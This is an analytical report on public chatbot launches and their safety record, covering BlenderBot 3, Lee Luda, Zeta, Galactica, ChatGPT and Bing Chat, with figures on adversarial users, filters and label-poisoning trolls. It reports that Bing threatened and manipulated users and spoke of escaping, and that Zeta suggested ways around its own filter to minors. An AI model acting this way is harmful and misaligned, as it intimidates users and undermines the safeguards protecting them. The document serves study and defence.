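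*ConvAbuse* (2021) compares three chatbots, using 6,837 examples that several people labelled. At least one labeller saw abuse in 27% of the examples overall, and in 35% of those from Alana v2, a version of an Alexa Prize bot. Alana v2 had a female name and voice, and it received significantly more sexual harassment than CarbonBot, which had no apparent gender. The voice may have encouraged some of this, but the bots may also have attracted different people, and nobody tested both bots with the same users.

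### BlenderBot 3's safeguards

Meta launched BlenderBot 3 as a research demonstration on a public website on August 5, 2022, and asked visitors to accept its terms before they could chat. Under the main conditions listed in Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022), users had to be over 18, acknowledge that the bot might make untrue or offensive statements, and agree not to provoke offensive ones on purpose. A banner on the chat page warned that the bot had problems.

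BlenderBot 3 used a safety classifier and a keyword list to check each user message and each reply before it appeared (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022). If either filter flagged the text, the bot changed the subject. Separate checks covered self-harm and medical topics such as covid, for which the bot had prewritten answers. Changing the subject can interrupt an ugly exchange without a lecture, but Meta AI admits that it can also make the bot seem off-topic.

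Users could give any reply a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. A thumbs-down opened a menu of reasons, including "Rude / Inappropriate", and the bot then apologised.

Meta wanted BlenderBot to learn from the public, as Tay was also meant to do. Shuster and colleagues cite Tay as an example of what hostile users can do, and they therefore kept learning separate from chatting. Meta would collect conversations, filter them and use them to train a new version, while the model on the website stayed the same. This meant that a troll who spoiled one conversation could not teach BlenderBot a slur that it would repeat to the next visitor.

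### The first weekend

In *'It is painful to see some of these offensive responses'*, Meyer (2022) reported for Fortune that BlenderBot was soon repeating anti-Semitic tropes and denying that Donald Trump had lost the 2020 election. It also told people that it was a Christian and a plumber. Meyer, who writes from Berlin, could not try the bot because it was available only in the United States, and noted that this restriction spared Meta from dealing with countries such as Germany, whose laws are much less tolerant of Holocaust denial.

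On August 8, Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's fundamental AI research, defended the demo. Pineau called the offensive replies painful to see but argued that researchers need public demos to build robust chatbots. Meta had already collected 70,000 conversations, and users had flagged 0.11% of replies as inappropriate.

Later results support part of this defence. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, tested the original safety classifier on four public sets of examples. It scored between 80 and 94 out of 100 on a measure that combines how much unsafe text a filter catches with how often the text it flags is really unsafe. On BlenderBot's real conversations it scored 51. This test was harder because the classifier had already filtered those conversations, so the failures left in them were ones it had missed. Retraining it on labelled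 examples from the website raised its score to 98, but its score on one of the older tests, made up of messages that paid testers had written to fool a filter, fell from 86 to 79.

Meta withdrew Galactica, its other public demo of 2022, within days, but it kept BlenderBot online. BlenderBot's purpose helps explain why. Meta had told users to expect offensive replies and wanted to collect them, so bad answers were embarrassing but also useful as data.

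### Working out the effect of the audience

Xu and colleagues studied 227,637 conversations from August 5 to November 17, 2022. They called a conversation adversarial if the safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages, and standard otherwise. They describe about 30% of participants as adversarial, although they classified conversations rather than participants. Adversarial conversations made up 26% of the total and contained 29% of BlenderBot's replies.

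They then paid crowdworkers, people who do small tasks online, to judge about 13,000 messages. Three people judged each message and the majority decided.

| | Standard conversations | Adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Number of conversations | 167,509 | 60,128 |
| Share of BlenderBot's replies | 71% | 29% |
| Users' messages that crowdworkers judged inappropriate | 4.8% | 23.0% |
| BlenderBot's replies that crowdworkers judged inappropriate | 0.59% | 2.4% |
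| BlenderBot's replies that users flagged as inappropriate | 0.099% | 0.104% |

BlenderBot's overall failure rate is the average of its rates in the two groups, weighted by how many replies each group received:

(0.29 × 2.4%) + (0.71 × 0.59%) ≈ 1.1%

The crowdworkers' judgements across all conversations also put the share of inappropriate replies at 1.1%. At that rate, about 30,000 of the 2.76 million replies in the data were inappropriate, more than 60% of them in adversarial conversations.

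Now suppose that adversarial conversations supplied 80% of the replies:

(0.80 × 2.4%) + (0.20 × 0.59%) ≈ 2.0%

The failure rate nearly doubles, although the model and its filters are the same. With no adversarial conversations, the rate would be 0.59%. A company that compared two chatbots only by their failure rates could easily conclude that one had better filters when its users were just less hostile.

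The calculation assumes that BlenderBot's failure rate within each group would stay the same as the mix of users changed, but it might not. Tay's attackers became much more effective once they shared a trick, so a crowd made up mostly of trolls could push the adversarial rate above 2.4%. BlenderBot would still produce some inappropriate replies if all its users were friendly. A standard conversation contained about 12 replies from BlenderBot, so a failure rate of 0.59% meant roughly one inappropriate reply for every 14 or 15 conversations.

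### How firm is the 30%?

The size of the adversarial group depends heavily on the cut-off the researchers chose. When they lowered it from 5% of messages to 2%, the group grew from 26% of conversations to 42%, and at 1% it reached 47%. BlenderBot still did much worse in the adversarial group, where 1.8% or 1.9% of its replies were judged inappropriate, against 0.3% in the standard group. The difference between the groups is therefore better established than the number of hostile people.

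A single flag could also put a conversation with fewer than 20 messages in the adversarial group, and some flags were surely mistakes. The classifier meant to protect the conversations also sorted them, so hostility it missed would have counted as standard. Xu and colleagues refer to flagged messages "across the conversation", which may include BlenderBot's own. If so, a bad reply could help get its conversation classed as adversarial, which would exaggerate the difference between the groups.

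The data also leave out everyone who chose not to share their conversations. These people may have been ashamed of what they typed, or they may have wanted privacy, and there is no way to tell which from the shared conversations.

### Where the hostile users came from

The small number of users Meta recruited through advertisements before the launch were much less hostile than the people who came later. They set off the safety classifier less often and talked less about divisive politics and Meta itself. Xu and colleagues give no figures for this difference, but they attribute part of it to news coverage and social media, since stories about an offensive chatbot tend to attract people who want to see it be offensive.

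The first users in a staged release can therefore be misleadingly friendly, as the early subscribers to OpenAI's Dots may have been. Paying some people to attack the chatbot in the early stages would help, though they may also behave differently from the public.

Design can also influence how users behave. Xu and colleagues point to LIGHT, an online fantasy game in which users played a character alongside chatbots and were scored on how well they played it. Most of them behaved well. The researchers also found that giving BlenderBot a friendly cartoon face could encourage friendlier conversations. All users agreed in BlenderBot's terms not to provoke it, but this seems to have had less effect. Crowdworkers still judged almost a quarter of users' messages in adversarial conversations inappropriate.

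### Why user reports are poor monitoring

Users flagged about 0.1% of BlenderBot's replies as inappropriate, while crowdworkers put the true share at 1.1%. The low figure Pineau cited in defence of the bot was therefore weak evidence that offensive replies were rare.

Many of the flags were also doubtful. Crowdworkers reviewed all 2,272 replies that users had flagged as inappropriate and rated 45.8% of them good. Even if the remaining 1,230 or so all deserved their flags, users had reported only about 4% of the estimated 30,000 inappropriate replies. The crowdworkers may have misjudged some of the replies, since a remark about religion can hurt the person it is addressed to and seem harmless to three strangers.

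Users' reports also obscured the difference between the two groups. The crowdworkers judged BlenderBot's replies inappropriate about four times as often in adversarial conversations as in the others, yet users flagged replies at almost the same rate in both. This is likely partly because users who are trying to elicit inappropriate replies have little reason to report them. Also, only 31% of users gave any feedback.

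User reports can still help a reviewer with limited time decide which replies to check first. Crowdworkers judged 54% of the replies that users had flagged as inappropriate to be bad, compared with 17.5% of the replies that received no feedback. But to measure how often its chatbot fails, a company also needs to check a random sample of replies.

### Learning from helpers and trolls

Users' feedback can do more damage when a company trains on it. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, measured this in an experiment called SafetyMix. They trained a classifier to separate safe messages from unsafe ones, using 200 messages divided among simulated users, with about ten each. Simulated helpers labelled every message correctly, while trolls reversed the label 80% of the time.

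Ju and colleagues tested the classifier on 1,000 correctly labelled messages, giving equal weight to errors on safe and unsafe ones. Its error rate rose from 4% when all the users were helpers to 31% when half were trolls. These rates measure errors in sorting messages, not how often a chatbot trained this way would give offensive answers. They show how much worse a safety filter can get if its makers trust every user.

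The best defence looked at both users and individual messages:

1. Divide the training messages into several parts. For each part, train a temporary classifier on the others and have it label the messages in the part left out.
2. Compare its labels with the users' labels.
3. Discard everything from users who disagree with it too often.
4. From the remaining users, discard the individual messages on which they disagree with it.
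5. Train the final classifier on what is left.

This works because only about 40% of the labels in the mixed group are wrong, so the temporary classifiers still learn from more correct labels than incorrect ones. The procedure reduced the error rate from 31% to 12%. Discarding only whole users gave 23%, because trolls sometimes told the truth and that data was lost too. Discarding only individual messages gave 19%. Even if every troll had been correctly identified and removed, the error rate would still have been 8%, because there would have been less data to learn from. When nobody is hostile, the filtering raises the error rate from 4% to 5%.

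Filtering failed against what Ju and colleagues call gaslight trolls, who send only unsafe messages, word them to be hard to recognise, and label them all safe. The error rate was 21% without filtering and 28% with it. The training data contained no correctly labelled messages of this kind, so the classifier had little basis for detecting the false labels. Ju and colleagues consider this attack realistic, and none of their methods improved on ordinary training against it.

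They also tried a related method on 527 messages from real BlenderBot conversations. People who send one abusive message tend to send more, and judging a message partly by its sender's other messages identified troll-like messages better than judging each one alone.

### BlenderBot 3x

Xu and colleagues used the website's data to train an improved version, BlenderBot 3x. They first experimented with a smaller model, which got worse when they trained it to imitate everything users had written, as Tay's history would suggest. It improved when they had a classifier rate BlenderBot's past replies and trained the model to produce more replies like the good ones and fewer like the bad ones.

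In the full-size model, this increased the share of replies that crowdworkers rated good from 85.3% to 94.4%, and reduced inappropriate replies from 1.3% to 0.4%. The test used only conversations that were safe up to that point. But in the most hostile conversations, the smaller model trained on rated replies gave safe answers 59.8% of the time, slightly less often than the original's 64.2%.

More specific training made the smaller model safer. When Xu and colleagues taught it to answer unsafe messages with one stock sentence suggesting a change of subject, it gave safe replies 99.4% of the time in the most hostile conversations. But it also began to use the sentence in harmless conversations, and the share of its replies that the rating classifier rated good fell to 39.7%. Zo similarly refused to discuss a bar mitzvah.

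They corrected this by varying the sentence to mention the subject of the conversation and by adding examples of harmless conversations in which the model should not use it. The share of good replies returned to 90.4%, while safe replies in the most hostile conversations stayed above 99%. The safety figure may be too high, because they used the same classifier to choose the unsafe training examples and to judge the replies. New hostile users would have been a harder test.

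## Lee Luda before and after its relaunch

Unlike BlenderBot 3, a research demonstration, the South Korean chatbot Lee Luda was a consumer product that offered friendship. The startup Scatter Lab gave it the character of a 20-year-old student, launched it on Facebook Messenger on December 23, 2020, and suspended it about 20 days later. In October 2022, the company brought Luda back with the same character but with new data, software and rules. (Some English reports spell the name Iruda.)

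### Three weeks on Facebook Messenger

Luda attracted more than 750,000 users in three weeks, over 80% of them teenagers, according to Lee's *Controversial chatbot leaves lessons on AI use ethics*. Like XiaoIce, it relied on sentences that people had already written. It chose each reply from a database of 100 million messages that women in their twenties had sent on KakaoTalk, South Korea's main messaging app. This helped Luda sound like a real student.

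Lee Luda ran into trouble in January 2021 for three separate reasons: it wrote hateful replies, some users sent it sexually abusive messages, and Scatter Lab had built it from private messages without proper consent.

### Hateful replies

When asked about lesbians, Luda said it found them disgusting. It used the same word for subway seats reserved for pregnant women and insulted disabled and Black people, according to Buaeri in *AI 'Iruda' Service Temporarily Suspended*. These conversations were private, but screenshots soon made them public.

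Scatter Lab had tested Luda for about six months with roughly 2,000 people. Staff collected biased and violent keywords from those conversations and barred Luda from using them. In an interview with 채 (2021), in *Lee Lu-da 2.0*, chief executive Kim Jong-yoon admitted that a list drawn from 2,000 people was not enough for the 820,000 who eventually talked to Luda.

A simple calculation supports Kim's point. One screenshot of a hateful reply is enough to cause a scandal. Suppose one user in 10,000 would set off a particular hateful reply. A pilot with 2,000 similar users would have only an 18% chance of revealing it, but about 82 of the 820,000 users would see it.

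Size is a weak excuse for these replies, though, because asking a chatbot what it thinks of lesbians or disabled people is an obvious test. A few testers with a list of minority groups could probably have found the problem in an afternoon, whereas 2,000 people chatting as they pleased might never have raised the subject.

The keyword list also shared a weakness with the Alexa Prize blacklist, in that it could not catch ordinary words used hatefully. "Disgusting" was hateful here only because of the question before it. In its suspension statement, Scatter Lab said it had dealt with the known cases and was adding newly discovered expressions to the filter. A filter updated this way blocks an expression only after a user has seen it.

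### Sexual abuse of the persona

Some users steered conversations with Luda toward sexually explicit content and explained online how to do it. Like BlenderBot 3's hostile users, they had little reason to report replies they had set out to get.

Lee Jae-woong, former chief executive of the ride-sharing company Socar, blamed the choice of character. He argued that women of 20 are easy targets for sexual harassment in South Korea, and that a company that had considered this would have picked another age and gender. Kim replied that women in their twenties and thirties had developed Luda, and denied that they had made it for harassment. Kim's reply defends the developers' motives, but the criticism was about how users would foreseeably behave. *ConvAbuse* found a higher rate of sexual harassment for a chatbot with a female name and voice, which gives the criticism some support.

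The abuse was worse because Luda drew its replies from a database of real women's messages, many of them to partners. A man who coaxed an intimate sentence out of Luda may have been reading, perhaps without knowing it, something a woman had once written to her boyfriend.

### Private messages without consent

Scatter Lab obtained the messages through two earlier apps, Text At and Science of Love. Users of Science of Love submitted their KakaoTalk conversations, and the app estimated how much affection the other person felt for them.

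South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission announced its decision on Scatter Lab on April 28, 2021. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, the commission found that the company had trained Luda's model on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 users without trying to delete or encrypt names, phone numbers and addresses. Scatter Lab pointed to the words "New Service Development" in the terms that users accepted when they logged in. The commission ruled that this was not explicit consent, because users could not have guessed from those words that their messages would be used to build a chatbot. In Yonhap's *Chatbot Luda controversy leave questions over AI ethics, data collection* (2021), the lawyer Kim Borami pointed out that the other people in the conversations had not agreed to anything.

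Scatter Lab had also posted AI models on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, along with 1,431 messages that revealed 22 first names and 34 locations. It had collected data from children under 14 because none of its services checked ages.

The commission found eight violations and ordered the company to pay 103.3 million won, then about $92,900, or roughly 15 cents for each of the 600,000 users. Losing its data probably hurt Scatter Lab more than the penalty did. Koo reports in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded* that, within days of the suspension, the company decided to discard Luda's database and conversation model once the investigations ended.

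The company said it had removed names, numbers and Latin letters. It may have meant from the database of replies, while the commission's finding was about the much larger set of training messages. The company also admitted to reporters that its filter had missed some names.

The privacy failure would have happened even if every user had been polite and every reply harmless. Scatter Lab apologised for both the hateful replies and its handling of the data, so it is impossible to say which ended the first version.

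### What users posted on a fan forum

*RICoTA* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of what people tried with Luda. It uses 609 conversations that users had posted as screenshots on the Lee Luda board of DC Inside, a South Korean forum similar to Reddit. For an earlier study, three Korean speakers had labelled each conversation with the user's apparent purpose.

| Apparent purpose | Conversations | Share |
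|---|---|---|
| No test, only casual conversation | 300 | 49% |
| Testing Luda's technical limits | 109 | 18% |
| Raising social issues to see its reaction | 70 | 11% |
| Dating simulation or sexual "taming" | 59 | 10% |
| Hate speech or harassment | 51 | 8% |
| Extracting private information | 20 | 3% |

"Taming" means working on Luda until its replies suit the user. The categories are less distinct than their names suggest. Choi and colleagues define "hate speech or harassment" only as sexual harassment and abnormal sexual desires, so the 51 conversations are a poor measure of attempts to provoke bigotry. Conversations classed as attempts to extract private information could also be innocent. In one that GPT-4 put in this category, the user asked about Luda's university and height, and Luda named a women's college and said it was 163 centimetres tall.

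The forum posts probably make testing look more common than it was, so they don't show that half of Luda's users were testing it. Visitors to a fan forum care more about a chatbot than most of its users do, and they post the conversations they find funny, touching or shocking. One enthusiast can post 20 conversations, while hundreds of thousands of users post none. However, people who abused Luda in private may have kept quiet about it. Choi and colleagues also left out 30 other conversations on which the original researchers disagreed, which removed some of the most ambiguous cases.

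A random sample from Scatter Lab's logs would have avoided most of these problems. The BlenderBot 3 figures at least did not depend on which conversations users chose to post.

### What changed in version 2.0

Scatter Lab replaced Luda's training data. The Asia Business Daily's *Friendly Art Major Oppa and Counseling... Scatter Lab Creates 'Best Friend' AI* reports that the new data contained no specific information about gender or age, which the company hoped would reduce bias. Kim said in 2021 that Scatter Lab was asking Science of Love users for consent again and removing details that could identify them. Three people checked whether sentences were discriminatory.

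The new Luda also wrote its own sentences. In Kim's example, it might produce "I'm working hard" from the message "I'm still doing this". Users were therefore much less likely to receive a stranger's private message word for word, but the company could no longer check the possible replies before launch.

Scatter Lab therefore added a model to detect sexual, aggressive or biased messages from users during conversations. When the model found one, Luda avoided the subject or gave a prepared answer, such as "Isn't that a prejudice?" Such an answer at least responds to what the user said, whereas Zo refused to discuss whole subjects.

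In August 2022, the company also introduced penalties for abusive users. A penalty can discourage someone from trying again, which a blocked message may not do. But a mistaken penalty is more serious than a mistakenly blocked message, because a harmless user can lose access to a chatbot they regard as a friend. Choi and colleagues asked GPT-4 to identify the purpose of the 609 forum conversations, and its answers matched the human labels only 38% of the time. It often labeled a conversation as a test when people had labeled it as casual. GPT-4 is now an old model, and spotting an abusive message is easier than guessing a motive. Still, the result is a reason to base penalties on repeated abuse rather than a single suspicious exchange.

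The last big change was Luda's move from Facebook Messenger to an app that Scatter Lab ran itself. This probably made penalties easier to enforce, since the company controlled the accounts. It may also have changed the audience, because people had to install an app to talk to Luda.

### What 99.56% means

Scatter Lab ran a trial from October 4 to 23, 2022, and launched version 2.0 on October 27. According to Lee in *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training*, the company rated 99.56% of a random sample of replies safe, against a target of 99%.

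The remaining 0.44% amounts to 4,400 unsafe replies per million, compared with the 10,000 the target would have allowed. Scatter Lab also said that more users in the trial had over 300 exchanges with Luda on their first day. At the measured rate, 300 replies would include one or two unsafe ones on average.

The announcement did not name an outside checker or give the sample size, so the figure may be less exact than its two decimal places suggest. If the company checked 10,000 replies, it found 44 unsafe ones, and the true rate could easily be from 3,200 to 5,900 unsafe replies per million. A smaller sample would widen that range.

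Results with hostile users could also have been much worse than the average, as they were for BlenderBot 3, especially if the trial attracted mostly eager fans. The figure also doesn't show that Luda was safer than BlenderBot, because crowdworkers judged BlenderBot's replies by a different standard and in a different language.

### How much the two versions prove

Luda 2.0 fared much better than its predecessor. Scatter Lab later added a male counterpart, Kang Daon, and reported two million users. Users spent an average of 16 minutes a day with Luda.

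The company, country and character stayed the same after the relaunch, so none of them can have made the collapse of January 2021 inevitable. A young female persona may attract harassment, but version 2.0 kept that persona and did not collapse. The length of testing does not explain the difference either, because the first Luda had a pilot of about six months, while the trial before the second launch lasted less than three weeks, although it followed more than a year of rebuilding.

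The comparison cannot show which change helped most, because Scatter Lab changed the data, the model, the filters, the penalties and the app together. By 2022, Luda was also no longer a novelty that hundreds of thousands of teenagers were trying at once. The new consent procedure addressed the privacy failure but could not have prevented a hateful reply. The safeguards against abuse are a plausible reason for the better conversations, but a smaller and friendlier audience could have had much the same effect.

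Sending the fan-forum messages to both versions, or running the original model with the new filters, would help separate these causes. Neither test is possible because Scatter Lab discarded the original model, which made sense for privacy.

### Zeta

By 2024, Scatter Lab had moved from a single chatbot friend to Zeta, an app on which users create characters and act out stories with them. *This is the AI chatbot captivating 1 million Korean teens* (Moon, 2025) reports that Zeta had about 900,000 monthly users in August 2025. In June of that year, users spent an average of two hours and 46 minutes a day on the app.

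Zeta's characters were less restrained than Luda 2.0 was supposed to be. When a reporter for The Asia Business Daily tried Zeta in April 2025, characters swore freely, and one called "Stalker An Sumin" installed a hidden camera in a men's locker room. When the reporter swore at a character from Naver Webtoon, a comics service, the character replied, "You should watch your language." Moon easily nudged a Zeta character into erotic but not explicit exchanges. Both reporters were trying to elicit problematic replies, so their tests show that such replies were easy to get, but not how often ordinary users received them.

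By then Scatter Lab had experience and detection software, but it was selling a different product. A school bully character who politely asked users to mind their language would spoil the story, and Jung Ji-su, who led the product, told Moon that unpredictability makes Zeta fun. The app often shows users two possible replies, and the company retrains the model on their choices. This training favors the reply users enjoy more, which may not be the safer one.

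Ha Joo-young, the company's lawyer, conceded that the filters were imperfect and said no system could be flawless with 2.3 billion conversations a month. If each conversation contained only one reply, and 0.44% of Zeta's replies were unsafe, as with Luda 2.0, users would receive about 10 million unsafe replies a month.

In October 2026, the office of Hwang Jung-a, a member of parliament, tested Zeta's safe mode, which applies to users who have not verified that they are adults. The filter blocked about 200 harmful replies. However, *AI챗봇 미성년 캐릭터 성폭력 묘사에 필터 우회법까지 제시* (강, 2026) reports that after repeated attempts, some descriptions of sexual violence involving underage characters got through, and the chatbot suggested ways around the filter. According to Scatter Lab, 380,000 of Zeta's 1.48 million monthly users were 19 or under, so the filter failed in the mode meant for about a quarter of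 its users.

The company responded with new penalties. If the filter repeatedly blocks replies in the same story, Zeta first warns the user, then halts the conversation, and finally resets the story. This should deter some persistent users, but it does not address the problem of a model that helps them evade the filter. Scatter Lab promised a separate fix for that by the end of the year, along with monthly tests in which people try to break the safeguards.

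On November 7, 2026, Scatter Lab announced that new users could no longer download Zeta from Apple's App Store. Existing users could keep the app, and new iPhone users could still reach Zeta through its website. Apple was tightening its rules on AI companions at the time, but Scatter Lab said Apple had given it no specific reason. *'19금' 캐릭터챗 심의 초읽기…업계, 청소년 보호 고삐* (이, 2026) reports that ten days after the announcement, the company put a new safety team directly under its chief executive and assigned half of its main AI developers to models that check content and conversations. South Korea's media standards commission was still considering whether to classify Zeta as harmful to young people.

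## Galactica, ChatGPT and Bing Chat: launches from November 2022 to February 2023

Less than three weeks after Lee Luda returned, Meta opened a public demo of Galactica, a language model for scientists, and took it down on the third day. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later, on November 30, 2022. Like Galactica, ChatGPT invented facts, but it stayed online and had an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months. In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, using a newer OpenAI model. Ten days later, Microsoft limited each conversation to five questions because the chatbot had sent some users threats and declarations of love.

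### What Meta offered scientists

Galactica continued text that the user had begun instead of holding a conversation, so it was not strictly a chatbot. Its training data consisted of 106 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from 48 million scientific papers (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, *Galactica*, 2022). According to VentureBeat (2023), Meta advertised that it could summarise research, solve maths problems, and write encyclopedia articles and scientific code.

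Users soon got Galactica to write confident-sounding nonsense. Semafor mentions a fake study on the benefits of eating crushed glass. The demo ran a base model, without the post-training that teaches a model to refuse some requests. When a base model is given the title of a paper, it writes whatever text is most likely to follow, and papers usually support their titles.

Meta had added a filter, but it blocked some harmless requests and missed some harmful ones. It blocked requests to write about naked mole rats, yet Galactica gave one user simple instructions for making a bomb, according to *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022). The filter used a list of blocked words, which probably included "naked".

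Taylor and colleagues were more cautious in their paper than Meta was in its advertising. They wrote that language models needed a way of verifying their output before anyone used them in a finished product, but they had not built such a check. They also tested Galactica on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about health, law, finance and other subjects. The largest version chose the true answer 26% of the time. That beat two general-purpose models, OPT (21%) and BLOOM (19%), but Galactica still got about 600 questions wrong despite its carefully chosen training data.

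### The critics and the defence

Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, warned that Galactica could produce scientific papers that looked authoritative but were false, as Andrew Ng recounts in *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident*. The biologist Carl Bergstrom objected that Meta had presented Galactica as a place to get facts when it worked more like autocomplete, according to an article reposted by World Culture Pictorial. These objections are strong because few readers check every reference in a paper, so they treat citations and equations as signs that the author has done the work, and Galactica could generate both without that work having been done.

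Ross Taylor, who led the Galactica project, has both defended and criticised the launch. In a statement that Willison (2023) reproduced, Taylor said the team of eight was overstretched and had released a base model "without checks", relying on four disclaimers on the demo page to warn people about invented facts. The team wanted to learn what scientists would ask. Journalists instead tested the model on subjects outside its field, which Taylor called a "free goal" for them.

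Taylor told Lambert, in *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents*, that the team had made the demo's citations worse by raising its temperature to 0.7 to get better prose. Temperature controls how often the software picks something other than the most probable next word. Raising it hurts citations because a citation usually has only one correct answer. Suppose the model gives the right reference a probability of 60% and a wrong one 40%. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the right one, but at 0.7 it picks the wrong one about 36% of the time.

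This explains some of the false references, though not the article about crushed glass. The complaint about journalists is weaker because Meta had opened the demo to everyone. A test limited to a few hundred scientists would have collected the questions the team wanted, and Ng recommended limited trials like this.

Joelle Pineau, who had defended BlenderBot 3 that August, told VentureBeat that Galactica was a research project and that people had wrongly expected a product. She said Meta withdrew the demo so that nobody would be misled into using it as a product. Taylor hinted to Lambert at other reasons, saying that they would astonish people but that Taylor might not be free to discuss them. The public explanation may therefore be incomplete. Meta withdrew only the demo, and The Conversation noted that the code remained available to anyone who could run it.

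### ChatGPT's low-key release

OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a free "research preview". The first limitation listed in the launch post was that it could give answers that sound plausible but are wrong or nonsensical (OpenAI, 2022). The highest guess in an OpenAI staff betting pool was 100,000 users in the first week, according to an extract posted by Willison (2023), but ChatGPT reached a million in five days.

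The model behind ChatGPT was a version of GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had already offered to software developers. Four of ChatGPT's makers described the preparations for its launch in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023). Employees and outside groups tried to provoke unwanted replies, and trusted users tried it early. The team found unwanted replies, but GPT-3.5 produced the same kinds, so they did not see a new risk. John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder, said their biggest worry was invented facts. They went ahead because limited tests suggested that ChatGPT was somewhat more factual and safer than other models.

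ChatGPT's training differed from Galactica's. OpenAI had people write sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and trained the model to imitate them. Other people then ranked several replies to the same message. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model that scores replies, and adjusted ChatGPT to produce replies with higher scores. The raters favoured replies that refused bad requests or were honest about coming from a machine, which is why ChatGPT often called itself "a language model trained by OpenAI".

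The same method is much less effective at teaching a model to say when it lacks the information to answer. According to OpenAI's post, this is because the person writing a sample answer has different information from the model. If the writer knows the date of a battle and the model doesn't have it, imitating the writer teaches the model to state a date anyway. Training the model to be more cautious makes it decline questions it could answer correctly.

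OpenAI also used a separate filter, its Moderation API, to warn about or block some unsafe content. It asked users to report the filter's mistakes and offered them a chance to win up to $500 in credits for useful feedback.

### Why ChatGPT stayed up

On launch day, a user asked ChatGPT for a nonfiction-style story about the health benefits of crushed glass, and it wrote one. VentureBeat reported that Gary Marcus, a critic of language models, responded, "Who needs Galactica when have ChatGPT?" The two failures differed because this user had asked for a story. Still, people could get dangerous nonsense about crushed glass from both systems within about two weeks, and only Meta withdrew its demo.

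Pineau said the fabrications that surprised people in 2022 would hardly have been news a year later. That is true, but it cannot explain why ChatGPT survived, because ChatGPT launched only two weeks after Galactica, too soon for the public to have got used to them.

The companies' claims about their systems better explain the different outcomes. Meta and OpenAI both warned that their systems made things up, but Meta's warning undercut the use it was advertising. A scientist has little use for an encyclopedia article that may be false, and checking it could take longer than writing it. OpenAI offered a conversation, which people could enjoy or use to draft an email even if some of the facts were wrong. Liam Fedus, one of ChatGPT's makers, told Heaven that they had not wanted to oversell it. According to Business Insider, Fedus later recalled that Galactica had gone offline shortly before ChatGPT's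 launch, so OpenAI's staff had a recent example of a badly received demo.

The companies' reputations probably mattered too. Ng thought that widespread distrust of Meta had made the reaction to Galactica harsher, and pointed to Stability AI, a little-known company that had released an image generator with few safeguards and met little criticism. Taylor doubted that better training would have saved Galactica, because people still associated Meta with the 2016 American election. But distrust alone was not enough to force a withdrawal, since Meta had kept BlenderBot 3 online in August 2022. Meta had not offered BlenderBot 3 as a research aid, as it did Galactica.

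ChatGPT's training and testing must have spared OpenAI some embarrassment, because the chatbot refused many requests that a base model would have continued. Users still got round the refusals easily. In the weeks after launch, OpenAI's staff reviewed the worst examples and added successful tricks to the data for training and testing later versions, which let them respond without closing the service. In Taylor's view, the chat window also helped because it made a language model easy to use.

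Nobody can rank these causes from the launches of Galactica and ChatGPT alone. A demo of Galactica trained like ChatGPT, or one that Meta had described as an experiment in autocomplete, would have helped to separate the effect of training from the effect of the companies' claims.

### Bing Chat's first ten days

Microsoft (2023) announced the new Bing on February 7, promising better search and more complete answers. It opened the chatbot to people on a waiting list and soon had testers in more than 169 countries. Microsoft combined a new OpenAI model with current Bing results in an arrangement it called Prometheus, according to Windows Central's *New Bing's 'Sydney' personality was secretly in testing for years by Microsoft*.

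*Bing Unbound*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, collected some of the replies that testers shared. When one asked for showtimes for the latest *Avatar* film, Bing insisted that it was February 2022 and that the film was not out yet. After the user corrected it, Bing threatened to end the conversation unless they apologized. Another user had tweeted about getting the chatbot to reveal its system prompt. Bing found the tweets and warned that it could expose the user's personal information and ruin their chances of getting a job.

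In the most famous conversation, New York Times columnist Kevin Roose talked to Bing about psychology and asked about its inner desires. It replied that its name was Sydney (Microsoft's old code name for the chatbot), that it wanted to escape from the search engine, and that it loved Roose. It also insisted that Roose and his wife did not love each other. A model can produce text about wanting freedom without wanting anything. There are many stories about lonely machines, and questions about secret desires make answers in the style of those stories more likely.

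Microsoft reported in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week, that 71% of ratings for the AI-written answers were positive. It said problems arose in conversations of 15 or more questions because very long conversations could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Microsoft added that this took a lot of prompting, so most people would not run into it.

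That account fits Roose's conversation better than it fits the exchange about *Avatar*. *Bing Unbound* describes only a request for showtimes and a few corrections before Bing demanded an apology. Longer conversations may have made hostile replies more frequent, but a tester could apparently get one in a short chat.

### The complaint from India

Microsoft had been testing earlier versions of Bing Chat in India since late 2020. On November 23, 2022, a week before ChatGPT's launch, a user named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum that the chatbot, Sydney, had become rude when Gupta compared it with a robot called Sofia. According to the post, when Gupta mentioned reporting it, Sydney answered that nobody would listen and that "you are irrelevant and doomed". Mollman (2023), in *You are irrelevant and doomed*, could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but they closely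 resembled those other people received in February 2023.

Semafor reported that the forum's customer-service representative did not understand the complaint and asked whether it was about Bing. Another user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. Three months later, Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge of Bing, said that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later admitted that the team had missed some cases.

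The Star's *Microsoft was tuning AI months before disturbing responses arose* (2023), by contrast, reports that the company had spent months adjusting its models to fix aggressive replies dating back to November. Some staff may have been working on the problem while Parakhin was unaware of the complaints. Either way, Microsoft's staged release had produced a useful warning, but the company launched worldwide without solving the problem. Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, told Roose that such behaviour would be impossible to discover in the lab, but Gupta had already discovered it in the trial Microsoft was running outside the lab to find such problems.

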